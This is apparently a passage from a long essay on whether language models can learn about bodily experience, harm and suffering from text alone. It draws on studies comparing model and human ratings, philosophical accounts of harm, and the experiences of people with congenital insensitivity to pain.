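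The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The one change they had to make was to ask how far "human beings", rather than "you", experience a word through the senses, because the models kept replying that they had no body. As with a similar change that Speed and colleagues made for their blind participants, the answers show what a model has learned about people's experience, whether or not it has any of its own.

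The models' ratings of valence correlated strongly with people's average ratings, at 0.90 for GPT-3.5, 0.93 for GPT-4, 0.78 for PaLM and 0.87 for Gemini. To judge whether lower correlations on other qualities were really poor, the researchers compared the typical agreement between a model and one person with the typical agreement between two people.

The table gives the gap between the two in standard deviations. Zero means the model agrees with a person about as well as another person does, a negative number means it agrees better, and a positive number means it agrees worse. Statisticians usually call a gap of 0.8 large.

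| Model | Learned from images, according to Xu and colleagues | Valence | Arousal | Interoception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | −0.61 | −0.48 | 1.84 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | −0.79 | −0.46 | 0.11 |
| PaLM | No | −0.17 | −0.36 | 3.46 |
| Gemini | Yes | −0.49 | −0.49 | 4.06 |

All four models matched people on whether a thing is good or bad and how exciting it is. On sensations inside the body, GPT-4 did about as well as another person would, while the other three were far off. Across the whole study, models matched people in 16 of 28 comparisons on general qualities, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six matches on the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe their movements in writing, or that understanding a movement depends more on having made it.

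The models were also less consistent about the body. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, an earlier version of the study published by Xu, Peng and colleagues in 2023, reports how closely each OpenAI model's answers agreed across four runs, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 scored 0.93 for valence but only 0.39 for interoception, while GPT-4 scored 0.95 and 0.65. The researchers had set the models to avoid random variation but shuffled the words between runs, which seems to have been enough to change many answers. GPT-3.5 is therefore unlikely to have learned a stable way to judge which things people feel inside their bodies.

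Good and bad are central to harm, so the results on valence are encouraging. But rating "injury" as bad doesn't require knowing how bad one injury is compared with another, or what the injured person feels.

### Did GPT-4 learn from text alone?

GPT-4 is the strongest model in both studies, but the two teams describe it differently. Hauptman and colleagues call their version text-only and say it learned exclusively from text. Xu and colleagues class GPT-4 as a visual model because OpenAI's technical report indicates that the company also trained it on images. The teams used different releases, but that probably doesn't explain the disagreement. A version that accepts only text may still have learned from images, and OpenAI has published too little about GPT-4's training to establish whether it did.

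If GPT-4 did learn from pictures, its estimates for fairy-tale books are weaker evidence of what language can teach about colour, and it is a poor stand-in for a person born blind. Xu and colleagues think that images made a difference. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the qualities that people rated as closely tied to vision, and the strength of that tie accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. But the figure was only 26 per cent when they compared Gemini with PaLM. GPT-4 was also a newer and generally better model than GPT-3.5, so images were not the only difference between them.

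A cleaner test compares a text model with a second model that developers made by adding vision to it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, did this as part of a study of 30 models. Their 1,400 multiple-choice questions included which fruit has the roughest skin, and whether someone's elbows are higher than their hips when their hands are behind their back. Across four such pairs, adding vision raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points. (The best model of any kind got 69 per cent, against 86 per cent for people, though much stronger models have come out since.)

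The dispute about GPT-4 probably matters less for harm than for colour. Gemini had learned from images and still did worst on interoception. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues point out in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) that a model trained on images as well as text still interprets "heat" without ever having felt warm.

### Correcting a model with human ratings

Poor ratings might mean that a model has learned little about the body, or that it has learned more than it can express on a scale from 0 to 5. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the ratings directly by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a limited set of examples, which here were people's ratings of how strongly they experience things through the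 senses and through movement.

Before this training, the model's arrangement of words by sense and movement correlated with people's at only 0.19. Training on ratings of about 2,400 English words raised the correlation to 0.72 on a separate set of words. Training on Dutch ratings also raised it, to 0.58, on English words, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses and the test included movement. The model could not have done this by memorising the answers.

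But the gains depended heavily on the form of the training. The researchers fine-tuned another copy on sensory ratings rewritten as questions and answers. When they then asked it for ratings, it was no better than the original model on 5 of 11 qualities, including interoception. This suggests the successful copies learned partly how people use a rating scale. The ratings also came from people with bodies, so the improvement shows what a model can learn from their corrections in addition to what they ordinarily write.

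Models can also agree with people about an emotion but disagree about the bodily sensations that accompany it. In an earlier study, more than 500 people looked at photographs, rated their beauty and reported the emotions and bodily sensations they felt. For *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, three leading models of early 2025, the same questions about 347 of those photographs.

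The models' answers about emotion largely matched people's. For both, beautiful images were associated with joy and admiration, and ugly ones with disgust and confusion. Their answers differed on where in the body people feel these things. In people, beauty was associated only with sensations in the upper abdomen. Most of the models showed no such link, and tended to report less sensation in the hands and feet for more beautiful images. In people, arousal was associated only with sensations in the lower abdomen, while the models often linked it to the whole body.

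Books say that a thrilling sight makes the heart race, the skin tingle and the knees go weak, so a learner who had only read about excitement might well wrongly expect people to feel it all over the body. People's own reports of where they feel beauty aren't a fully reliable standard, and Abe and colleagues say that the companies' efforts to make models behave well might also have affected the answers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that knows which emotion someone has also knows what is happening in their body.

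### Listing what comes to mind

All these studies told the model which quality to consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) also looked at what models produce without that instruction. It repeated a psychology experiment in which people read an abstract word, such as "justice", and list the properties or situations that come to mind. The instructions gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example for "sympathy".

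The researchers asked 21 models, including leading ones from early 2026, for four properties of each of 293 abstract words. They then sorted the answers into four types. For "sympathy", they classed a hug as something people can sense, friends as social, joy as an inner state, and the sun as a verbal association, meaning it is linked to sympathy but doesn't describe it.

Inner states and emotions made up 32.5 per cent of people's answers, compared with 13.5 per cent each for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and under 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models gave more verbal associations instead, which made up nearly half of their answers and about a quarter of people's.

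The models also differed from people over which words call feelings to mind. For each of the four types of answer, the researchers checked whether the words that drew it most often from people also drew it most often from the model. They then averaged the four correlations. The best model scored 0.38, while the researchers estimated that two panels of people would score about 0.97 with each other. Bigger models did no better than small ones, and one of the top two was Qwen3 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer.

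Translation could explain some of the gap, because the original words and respondents were German and the models worked in English. But a second experiment, based on another study with different instructions and categories, gave nearly the same result, with a best score of 0.37 against 0.92 for people. Comparing a single model with a panel of several people could also make the model seem less human, but pooling the answers of all 21 models raised the score only to 0.39.

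The gap mostly closed when the researchers asked the same models to rate words. The models rated how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to 14 qualities, including emotion, thought, morality and touch. The best model's ratings, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, correlated with people's at 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of about 0.87. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models averaged 78 per cent of the ceiling for rating and 32 per cent for listing.

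These ratings also update the results from GPT-3.5 and PaLM. The best models of 2026 scored nearly 0.9 on the sensory qualities. Qwen3 8B, a text-only model, reached 0.81 and did better overall than its counterpart with vision, which is stronger evidence of how much a model can learn from text than any result from GPT-4. Models still do poorly on movement, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12.

In the opening section's terms, the models had elicited knowledge of inner states but made little spontaneous use of it. In this they resembled the blind participants, who could name the colours of fruit but seldom sorted by colour. A tendency to neglect whatever one has never experienced can't fully explain both results, because the models have no senses either, yet they mentioned things that people can see, hear or touch about as often as people did.

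The training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant may partly explain why models give inner states as answers less often than people do. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two small models before and after this training, using the same prompt. Inner states made up about 23 or 24 per cent of the raw models' answers and about 17 per cent of the assistants'. Even the raw models gave them much less often than people did, so they had probably learned some of this habit from text.

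Changing the prompt didn't fix the problem. When the researchers told three leading models to recall moments when they had "personally experienced" the thing they were describing, the models' answers became less like people's. Telling them to write the first things an ordinary person would think of helped two of the three a little. When the models were asked for 12 properties instead of four, the share of properties that described inner states was still half the human level or less.

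Listing four words about "justice" is very different from advising someone, and nobody in the experiment was at risk of harm. Still, the results show how a test can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a housing office uses a model to draft eviction letters. If someone asks how strongly eviction relates to emotion, the model may answer much as a person would. If someone just asks for a letter, the model may write about notice periods and courts and leave out that the family will be frightened. Someone would have to read the letters to notice the omission, because the rating would not reveal it.

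### Where blind people and models differ

The differences between blind people and models matter more for harm than for colour.

The largest difference between blind people and language models is that blind people lack one sense and models lack all of them. Yang and colleagues note that blind people can draw on touch and hearing, which give them a richer experience of the world than a language model has. According to Ostarek and Bottini, some sounds may help blind people understand verbs of light.

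The colour experiments tested blind people on the one thing they had never experienced, and they could use everything else in their lives to make sense of it. A blind participant who says that colours "grab a kid's attention" may never have seen a colour, but she has been a child and has had her attention grabbed. She also knows pain, fear and grief at first hand, and these are the experiences that a model that feels nothing lacks. People with congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP) are closer to the model's position, though they still have emotions and most of their senses.

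By one estimate that Xu and colleagues cite, GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. Having so much text helps a model give correct answers, but it makes those answers harder to interpret. GPT-4 can correctly answer that aardvarks are brown and axolotls are pink, while many blind people are unsure what colour bananas are. Hauptman and colleagues point out that memorising stated facts is much more practical for a system with so much text and memory than for a person. A blind person who gives a good answer about an unfamiliar object probably reasoned their way to it, whereas a model's training text may have contained the answer or something very close to it.

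Blind people also learn through conversation, where they can ask questions and other people can correct their mistakes. A model gets none of this while it is learning to predict text. Companies usually add something a little like it afterwards, by training the model on answers that people have written or graded. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this can bring in knowledge that people got from their senses, though they doubt that it changed their main findings. The models that people use have therefore had some help from people with bodies, so the argument is not quite right to treat them as learning only from text.

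Blind people know what they are missing, as Kelli did even at four. Models are less dependable at recognizing what they lack. Asked how strongly they sense things, the models in one study replied that they had no body, while in the other GPT-4 wrote about the manuals it had seen. If a blind friend says that a jacket is red, it's natural to ask who told her. Readers have no such cue to check the source when a model writes about pain as if it has felt it.

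The comparison with blind people is therefore less useful than it first seemed. Models provide direct evidence that text can teach a good deal about colour and about which things people find good or bad, and this evidence doesn't depend on studies of blind people. The comparison would be most useful for inner states, where the evidence from models is much more mixed, but it helps least there because the blind participants had inner states of their own.

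## Which parts of harm and suffering can be learned from language

The argument's third premise, that harm and suffering are like colour in the relevant respects, combines two different concepts. Suffering exists only when someone feels it, but harm can go unfelt, as Isaac Brown's burns did. Language models also seem to have learned less about what people feel inside their bodies than about what people find good or bad. It therefore matters how much a learner can understand about harm without understanding feelings.

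### Harm as a comparison

The counterfactual comparative account is probably the most widely held view of harm among philosophers. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, gives a standard wording: an event or action harms someone overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. "Overall" matters because someone who breaks your leg while saving your life has probably benefited you. The account also explains how death can be a harm, since dying leaves someone worse off if she would otherwise have had a good future.

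The best-known difficulties for the account are pre-emption and failing to benefit, and philosophers often illustrate both with Batman. In the pre-emption case, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, and the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Intuitively, it did. In the other case, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, when Batman seems only to have failed to benefit him. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" because of such problems and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions.

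Carlson adds a case in which following the account would lead to a bad choice. A darts player can aim at either of two boards. The first pays $1,000 and has a thin ring around it that pays $1,200, but she isn't good enough to hit the ring on purpose. The second pays $100. If she hits the first board, she would most likely have hit the ring had she missed, so on this account hitting the board harmed her. If she hits the second, she would otherwise have won nothing, so hitting it benefited her. Yet she should clearly aim for the first board, because it pays more.

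LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a broader objection by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh. He argues that in most ordinary cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that they would not have been. For example, if a thief had not taken a bicycle, its owner might have enjoyed it for years or been hit by a lorry while riding it the next day.

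Having felt pain doesn't help with any of these problems, which are about what caused what, what would have happened otherwise and what people can expect of each other.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Researchers in AI have tried to make the comparison precise enough for a machine to use. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start by choosing a default action to compare with, such as giving a patient no treatment. In simple cases, the harm to the patient is then

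harm = max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

where U, short for utility, is a number for how good an outcome is for that patient. U(actual) is the utility of what happened, and U(default) is the utility of what would have happened under the default action. Taking the maximum keeps the harm at zero when the action made the patient better off, which counts separately as a benefit.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 patients in 100 survive.

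Suppose survival has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and the default is no treatment. Of 100 patients, 50 would recover on their own. Treatment 1 kills none of them and saves 30 of the other 50. Treatment 2 can cause a fatal allergic reaction, which Richens and colleagues assume is equally common in both groups of 50, so it kills 10 patients who would have lived and saves 40 who would have died. Both treatments save 30 more lives than doing nothing (30 − 0 and 40 − 10), but the expected harm per patient is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

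To make decisions reflect this difference, Richens and colleagues multiply the expected harm by λ, the degree of harm aversion, and subtract the result from the expected utility. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so Treatment 1 scores higher whenever λ is above zero. They say doctors also prefer Treatment 1.

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, which is roughly how well off someone could expect to be. On their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes this outcome instead of a better one. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount as

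harm = max(0, min(d, U(alternative)) − U(actual))

where d is the default utility. If several alternatives qualify, they use the one that gives the largest harm.

Their definition of causation handles Batman's heart attack by holding some of the facts fixed. The cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If we keep that fact and take away the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Batman did not harm Robin by not giving him golf clubs, because Robin had no reason to expect any and so was not left below the default. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, but not in a country where nobody expects tips.

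Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative. They count all 20 deaths under Treatment 2 as harms, including the 10 whom the disease would have killed anyway, because the treatment killed them first. Twenty patients also die under Treatment 1. If the effects of the treatments are independent, 80 per cent of those patients, or 16, would have lived on Treatment 2.

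| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died without treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0 | 10 |
| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16 | 20 |

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, which makes it look better than one that uses Treatment 2. That follows if avoiding harm is the only aim. On the weighted score, no treatment gets 0.5, so Treatment 2 beats it when λ is below 3. But Richens and colleagues used values of 10 and 100 when they applied their method to drug doses. At those values, a hospital with only Treatment 2 would leave its patients untreated.

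Richens and colleagues hold that the right default depends on the question. If a doctor has a duty to give Treatment 1 and gives nothing, the default is Treatment 1, and withholding it harms 30 patients in 100. In their counterexample to the rival definition, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way, yet the definition implies that the officer harmed him, because it allows us to hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired.

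The inputs to these calculations are survival rates, a model of what causes what, and a default, and no step involves a feeling. A learner can get all of these inputs from text, since medical papers report survival rates and people write a great deal about customs such as tipping. It will also find disagreements, such as whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about this may be assuming different defaults.

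### Harms that nobody feels

*Death* (Nagel, 1970) describes several misfortunes that the victim never feels. A man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. An executor ignores a dead man's will. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies whatever desires he has left. People would pity this man, though he doesn't mind his condition. Painless death is a harm of the same sort, and so are many lost opportunities. A student is worse off if a clerk loses a letter offering her a scholarship, even if she never hears about the offer.

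Nagel suggested that discovering a betrayal hurts because the betrayal was already bad. Some people disagree, holding that what you don't know can't hurt you and that betrayal is bad only because people suffer when they learn of it. If Nagel is right, understanding betrayal mostly requires understanding trust and loyalty, which people write about at length.

Feeling still matters indirectly. Nagel holds that death is bad because it takes away the goods of life, including perception, desire, activity and thought. A learner that doesn't know why being alive is good might know that death is a loss but not why the loss is so large. In *Harm*, De Villiers-Botha (2018) makes a related criticism of the comparative account, whose supporters like its apparent neutrality about what well-being is. De Villiers-Botha argues that this neutrality is illusory because people already rely on assumptions about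 well-being when they judge whether something is a harm.

### Where suffering enters

In the example by Richens and colleagues, utility depends only on survival, not on feelings. Suppose that Treatment 1 also put every patient through six weeks of severe pain, and that this reduced each patient's utility by p, on the scale where survival is worth 1. The treatment's expected utility would fall to 0.8 − p. Its expected harm would rise from 0 to 0.7p, because the pain would leave 70 patients in 100 worse off than no treatment: the 50 who would have recovered anyway and the 20 who die regardless. With λ at 1, Treatment 1 would score 0.8 − 1.7p, against 0.7 for Treatment 2. It would remain the better choice only if p were less than about 6 per cent of the value of surviving. The formula works with any value of p but doesn't determine it, so someone has to supply that value.

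In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh distinguishes harms that consist in losing well-being from harms that consist in the presence of ill-being. A learner can understand a loss by comparing someone's life before and after it. Severe pain is ill-being, and judging how bad it is requires more than that comparison.

People usually write about pain from memory, which is a poor guide to how long it lasted. In 1996 the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that patients' memories of how painful a colonoscopy had been depended mostly on its worst moment and its last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long the procedure lasted. A learner that relied on such memories might underrate a dull ache that lasts for months.

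Comparing harms to different people is harder. Adding them up assumes that one unit of harm to one person equals one unit to another, as Beckers and colleagues point out. They add that a policy that harms 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 seems much worse if all of them belong to one poor minority than if they are random members of the population, even when the total harm is the same. A text-only model can learn about that kind of unfairness from what many people have written about it. Human judges also have trouble telling whether two people's toothaches are equally bad, though someone who has had a toothache at least has one example to start from.

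Suffering also affects how people recognise wrongs. Schein and Gray, in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, propose that people condemn an act more strongly the more it violates a norm, arouses negative emotion and seems harmful. They think of harm as involving an intentional agent and a vulnerable victim. In an article for The Psychologist, Schein and colleagues (2015) add that the victim must be capable of pain and suffering, as children and puppies are. The theory also predicts that people who think an act immoral will tend to see harm in it.

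If this is right, writing about wrongdoing will often describe suffering victims, including some whom the writer perceived only because the act already seemed wrong. A model trained on this writing might do worst on wrongs with no visible sufferer, such as an undiscovered betrayal. It would also learn people's disagreements about who can be hurt. *Moral Disagreement across Politics* attributes much of the moral disagreement between liberals and conservatives to these differences.

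Critics think the theory is too simple. Pizarro and Tannenbaum argued in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy* that an earlier version may not account for several findings about moral judgement. Schein and colleagues claimed that debates about abortion depend on whether fetuses can feel pain. *Morals and harm*, a reader's letter in The Psychologist (2016), objected that people mostly disagree about principles, such as the woman's rights. The critics are probably right that people can think an act is wrong without thinking that anyone suffered. But most wrongs could still involve a suffering victim, and if so, a judge who misjudged suffering would get many ordinary cases wrong.

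### Pain compared with colour

In one way, pain should be easier to learn from text than colour, because it has many more causes and effects that people write about. Blind adults were good at working out why things have the colours they do, but less good at remembering which colour a banana is. Much of what there is to know about pain concerns causes and effects. Injuries usually cause it, pressing on the sore place makes it worse, and it makes people limp, lose sleep and ask for help. Even if nobody has ever written about a machine, someone who hears that it crushes fingers can infer that it hurts people, but not what colour it is.

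Pain's place among other experiences is also less arbitrary than colour's. Flipping a map of colour similarities leaves every distance unchanged, but pain and pleasure are much harder to swap. If they changed places and everything else stayed the same, people would pull their hands away from things that felt pleasant. We can therefore learn more about pain from a record of what people seek and avoid than we can about how red looks from a record of which fruits are red.

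Pain is only loosely connected to injury, though. Back pain can persist for years after an injury has healed, people can feel pain in an amputated limb, and Isaac was injured without feeling pain. A learner who treated injury as a measure of pain would misjudge these people. But these exceptions are well known, and text describes them too.

Pain may be harder than colour to learn from language in another way, because its badness may lie in how it feels. Mitchell, in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, imagines a torturer who drills into a tough, unafraid victim's tooth for two minutes but promises to repair the tooth and erase the memory afterwards. Even without fear, lasting damage or a bad memory, the pain itself still seems bad for the victim. By contrast, a blood clot in the brain can be bad for someone who feels nothing.

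A blind person who doesn't know how yellow looks can still know everything that matters about whether a banana is good to eat. But if Mitchell's example is right, a learner who knew only the causes and effects of pain would be missing what makes it bad, though it could still have read that pain is bad. Whether anyone can fully know that pain is bad without having felt it is a further question. Blind people's success with colour gives some reason to think a system could learn the causes and effects of pain from language, but little reason to think it could learn what makes pain bad.

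### Putting pain into words

A text-only model can learn about pain only if people can describe it. In *The Body in Pain* (1985), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argued that physical pain "does not simply resist language but actively destroys it", reducing people to the sounds they made before they could talk. Virginia Woolf complained in 1926 that English could express Hamlet's thoughts but had no words for the shiver and the headache.

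Doctors have got useful information about pain from ordinary words. In 1971 the psychologists Ronald Melzack and Warren Torgerson sorted 102 words for pain into groups and asked doctors, patients and students to rate how intense a pain each word implied. The ratings differed somewhat between doctors, patients and students, but all three largely agreed on the order. Melzack used these results to build the McGill Pain Questionnaire, published in 1975.

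The questionnaire has 78 words in 20 groups, and patients choose at most one word from each group. Words that come later in a group score more points. The group for heat runs "hot, burning, scalding, searing", so "scalding" scores 3. Other groups describe emotion, with words like "sickening" and "terrifying", and one rates the pain overall, from "annoying" to "unbearable". In 1976 David Dubuisson and Melzack gave the questionnaire to 95 patients who had one of eight kinds of pain, including toothache, arthritis and labour pain. A statistical procedure matched 77 per cent of the patients to the right kind of pain using only their chosen words.

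This doesn't refute Scarry, who knew the questionnaire and wrote about it with approval. Choosing words from a printed list is easier than finding them, and these patients were well enough to answer questions, whereas one of her main subjects was torture. Her claim is most convincing for extreme pain while it is happening, and less so for pain that people describe to a doctor or write about later. Such descriptions make up most of what a model can read about pain.

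Many words for pain, such as "stabbing" and "crushing", also refer to something that could cause it. Most people who report a stabbing pain have never been stabbed, so they must be relying on a general idea of what a knife does. A text-only model can have that idea too, and can work out that the pain is probably sudden, sharp and confined to one place. But the patient is describing a sensation, and most doctors can compare it with sharp pains they have had themselves.

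The questionnaire ranks pains much better than it measures how bad they are. It places "searing" above "hot", but a patient who scores 30 is not necessarily in twice as much pain as one who scores 15, and neither score gives a value for p in the treatment example. Health economists estimate such values by asking people how many years of life they would give up to be rid of a condition. A text-only model can read the published answers for conditions researchers have studied, but it would have to estimate the value for an unfamiliar pain from a description.

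## How people who cannot feel pain learn to avoid injury

Like a text-only model, people with congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP) know physical pain only through what other people say and do. But they have bodies to look after, so their mistakes can injure them. Those injuries are some of the best evidence of how far knowledge can replace a missing sensation.

### What people with CIP lack and what they keep

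People inherit congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP), most often through faults in one of three genes. Zhang, Sharif and colleagues (2016) explain in *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* that a fault in SCN9A leaves the nociceptors unable to respond to injury, while a fault in NTRK1 stops them from developing at all. Researchers discovered the form caused by faults in the third gene, PRDM12, more recently. Each form also has effects unrelated to pain.

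| Faulty gene | Other effects | Intellect |
|---|---|---|
| SCN9A | No sense of smell | Usually normal |
| PRDM12 | Few tears, often no blink when something touches the eye | Usually normal |
| NTRK1 | No sweating, poor sense of temperature | Often impaired |

People with any of these forms can usually feel touch, so they know when something has hit them. Zhang and colleagues interviewed five adults with the PRDM12 form. These adults could also feel itches and tickles, recognise spicy food as hot, and experience a full range of emotions, including painful ones.

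A few people with CIP have felt some pain. One of the five lacked pain only in the limbs and head. *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* describes a woman who felt no pain during appendicitis or childbirth but remembered having one tension headache.

### Teaching a child to say "ouch"

The first serious injuries often come with the first teeth. In MEL Magazine's *What It's Like When Your Body Can't Feel Pain*, Steven Pete, a 41-year-old man with CIP, says he chewed off the tip of his tongue at about six months old. Three of the five adults in the PRDM12 study had also bitten off the tips of their tongues as children. To find out what was wrong with Pete, a paediatrician held a lighter under his foot until the skin began to blister, and he didn't cry. Doctors now press a pen hard against a fingernail instead.

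Children who cannot feel pain face new dangers when they learn to walk. Tourne and Lawler (2022), in *The suffering of those who cannot feel pain*, report that a French father first noticed something was wrong when his daughter was learning to walk and her feet left trails of blood. At the time of the article, she and her younger sister, who also has CIP, were 12 and 13. Both needed crutches or a wheelchair because of repeated knee injuries and spent about three months of every year in hospital.

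Some protection requires nothing of the child. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* recommends stair gates, padded table edges, guards on heaters and close supervision in the kitchen. It advises teachers to get help after an accident even if the child doesn't seem hurt, and parents to look for new injuries every day, a job children take over as they grow up. The review also suggests swimming, cycling and ballet, which build strength and balance without the collisions of contact sports.

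Pete's parents taught him and his brother, who also had CIP, to say "ouch" whenever they bumped into something. They could feel the bump even though it didn't hurt, and saying the word reminded them to stop and check for damage. Pete still does it. He says that after many injuries he has also learned how much force or heat is too much.

Checking for injuries works only if they leave noticeable signs. Cox, Sheynin and colleagues (2010), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, describe three young sisters with the SCN9A form. Swelling revealed a broken shoulder in one, and a limp revealed a broken shin in another. But Zhang and colleagues found that infections in their patients caused much less inflammation than doctors expected. People with the SCN9A form also can't smell, which might otherwise help them notice scorched skin or an infected wound.

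Sometimes a physical barrier prevents more injury than training does. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* (Abdel-bari, Fawzy and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-year-old boy who probably had the NTRK1 form and had pulled out several of his own teeth. The researchers trained him and his family in breaking harmful habits and gave him a hard plastic guard to wear over his teeth at night. Six months later he was biting his lips and tongue much less, and an ulcer on his tongue had healed. The researchers credit the guard, which kept his teeth away from his tongue and lips regardless of whether he had learned to avoid biting them.

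### How well people with CIP do

Outcomes vary even within a family. Boughalem, Ciorna-Monferrato and colleagues (2024), in *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region*, describe a seven-year-old boy with the SCN9A form who had fractured his skull several times by knocking his head. His aunt had the same faulty gene and felt no pain either, but she had no record of fractures or of injuring herself. She did have damaged joints, so she seems to have avoided sudden injuries but not gradual ones.

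*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* notes that few males with CIP are older than 20. It links this to behaviour that comes from feeling no pain, such as taking more risks, picking fights and doing extreme sports. It gives no figures, and its authors knew of fewer than 30 people with CIP in the United Kingdom. Early death is not inevitable, since four of the five adults Zhang and colleagues interviewed were men and all five were at least 23, though researchers can only interview people who have survived.

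Painlessness may make the risks that young men take anyway more dangerous, but it can't explain a shortage of men with CIP on its own, because women with CIP don't feel pain either. Being expected to die young could also matter. Pete says that adults told him throughout his childhood that he probably wouldn't live to 10, or 13, or 18, and that hearing this can make a person reckless.

Abdel-bari and colleagues report that nearly 20 per cent of children with the NTRK1 form once died before the age of three, but that outcomes have improved considerably. They attribute the improvement to earlier diagnosis, closer monitoring and better care, which means the adults around the children deserve much of the credit. The deaths are also an imperfect measure of how dangerous painlessness is, because children who can't sweat can die of overheating. The oldest patient mentioned in *Recurrent Osteomyelitis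 in a Paediatric Patient with a Novel NTRK1 Mutation* was 33.

### Why the injuries continue

Someone with CIP could keep getting injured for at least three reasons. They may not know what is dangerous, they may not notice when damage occurs, or they may know and notice but not be deterred.

Ignorance of what causes injury matters most in early childhood. No baby, with or without congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP), knows that biting its tongue does damage. Ignorance explains much less among adults of normal intellect. *The Gift Nobody Wants* (Brand and Yancey, 1993) describes James, a patient with CIP who had already lost parts of both legs. The surgeon Paul Brand warned him and other patients to think all day about how they might be hurting themselves. Not long afterwards, Brand found James straddling a hot car engine on his stumps, pushing a sharp-edged wrench with all his weight.

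Adults who cannot feel pain may still not know about dangers that pain normally leads people to avoid without thinking. People with feeling in their feet change their stride on a long walk and shift their weight while standing, usually without knowing that this protects them. Brand found that people without feeling in their feet kept the same stride and pounded the same patch of skin for miles. Telling them to walk differently would help only if they remembered to do it every few minutes.

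Many injuries in adults who cannot feel pain happen because they don't notice damage. In his early thirties, Pete flew off a snow tube and landed so hard that his legs went over his head, then got up and walked away. About three months later, when he was losing feeling in one arm, a scan showed three fractures in his spine. He knew that falls could break bones, and he had been checking himself after bumps since childhood, but he couldn't see his spine. The adults in the PRDM12 study developed infections in their hands and feet overnight and couldn't recall any injury that might have caused them.

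People who have felt pain and then lose the ability to feel it get similar injuries. Brand and Yancey describe a professional basketball player, Bob Gross, whose team doctor injected a strong painkiller into his injured ankle before a game. A bone in the ankle broke with a snap heard throughout the arena, and Gross ran up and down the court twice more before he collapsed. He must have known from past injuries what an injured ankle feels like, but that knowledge didn't help him notice the new injury.

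A little remaining feeling can also prevent many injuries. Pedro, one of Brand's patients, had lost the feeling in his left hand to leprosy, except in a spot on the palm about the size of a small coin. He tested the heat of a coffee cup with that spot before picking it up, and he kept the hand free of damage for fifteen years.

Some injuries are hard to explain as a failure to notice. Tanya, a girl with CIP whom Brand treated, bit off the tip of a finger at about 18 months old and painted with the blood. Her parents tried to teach her not to bite, but she laughed at spankings. She may not have understood that fingers don't grow back, but she learned that she could get her way by lifting one to her teeth. Boughalem and colleagues describe a male patient in Pakistan who put knives through his arms, which he could hardly have failed to notice, and later died jumping off a roof.

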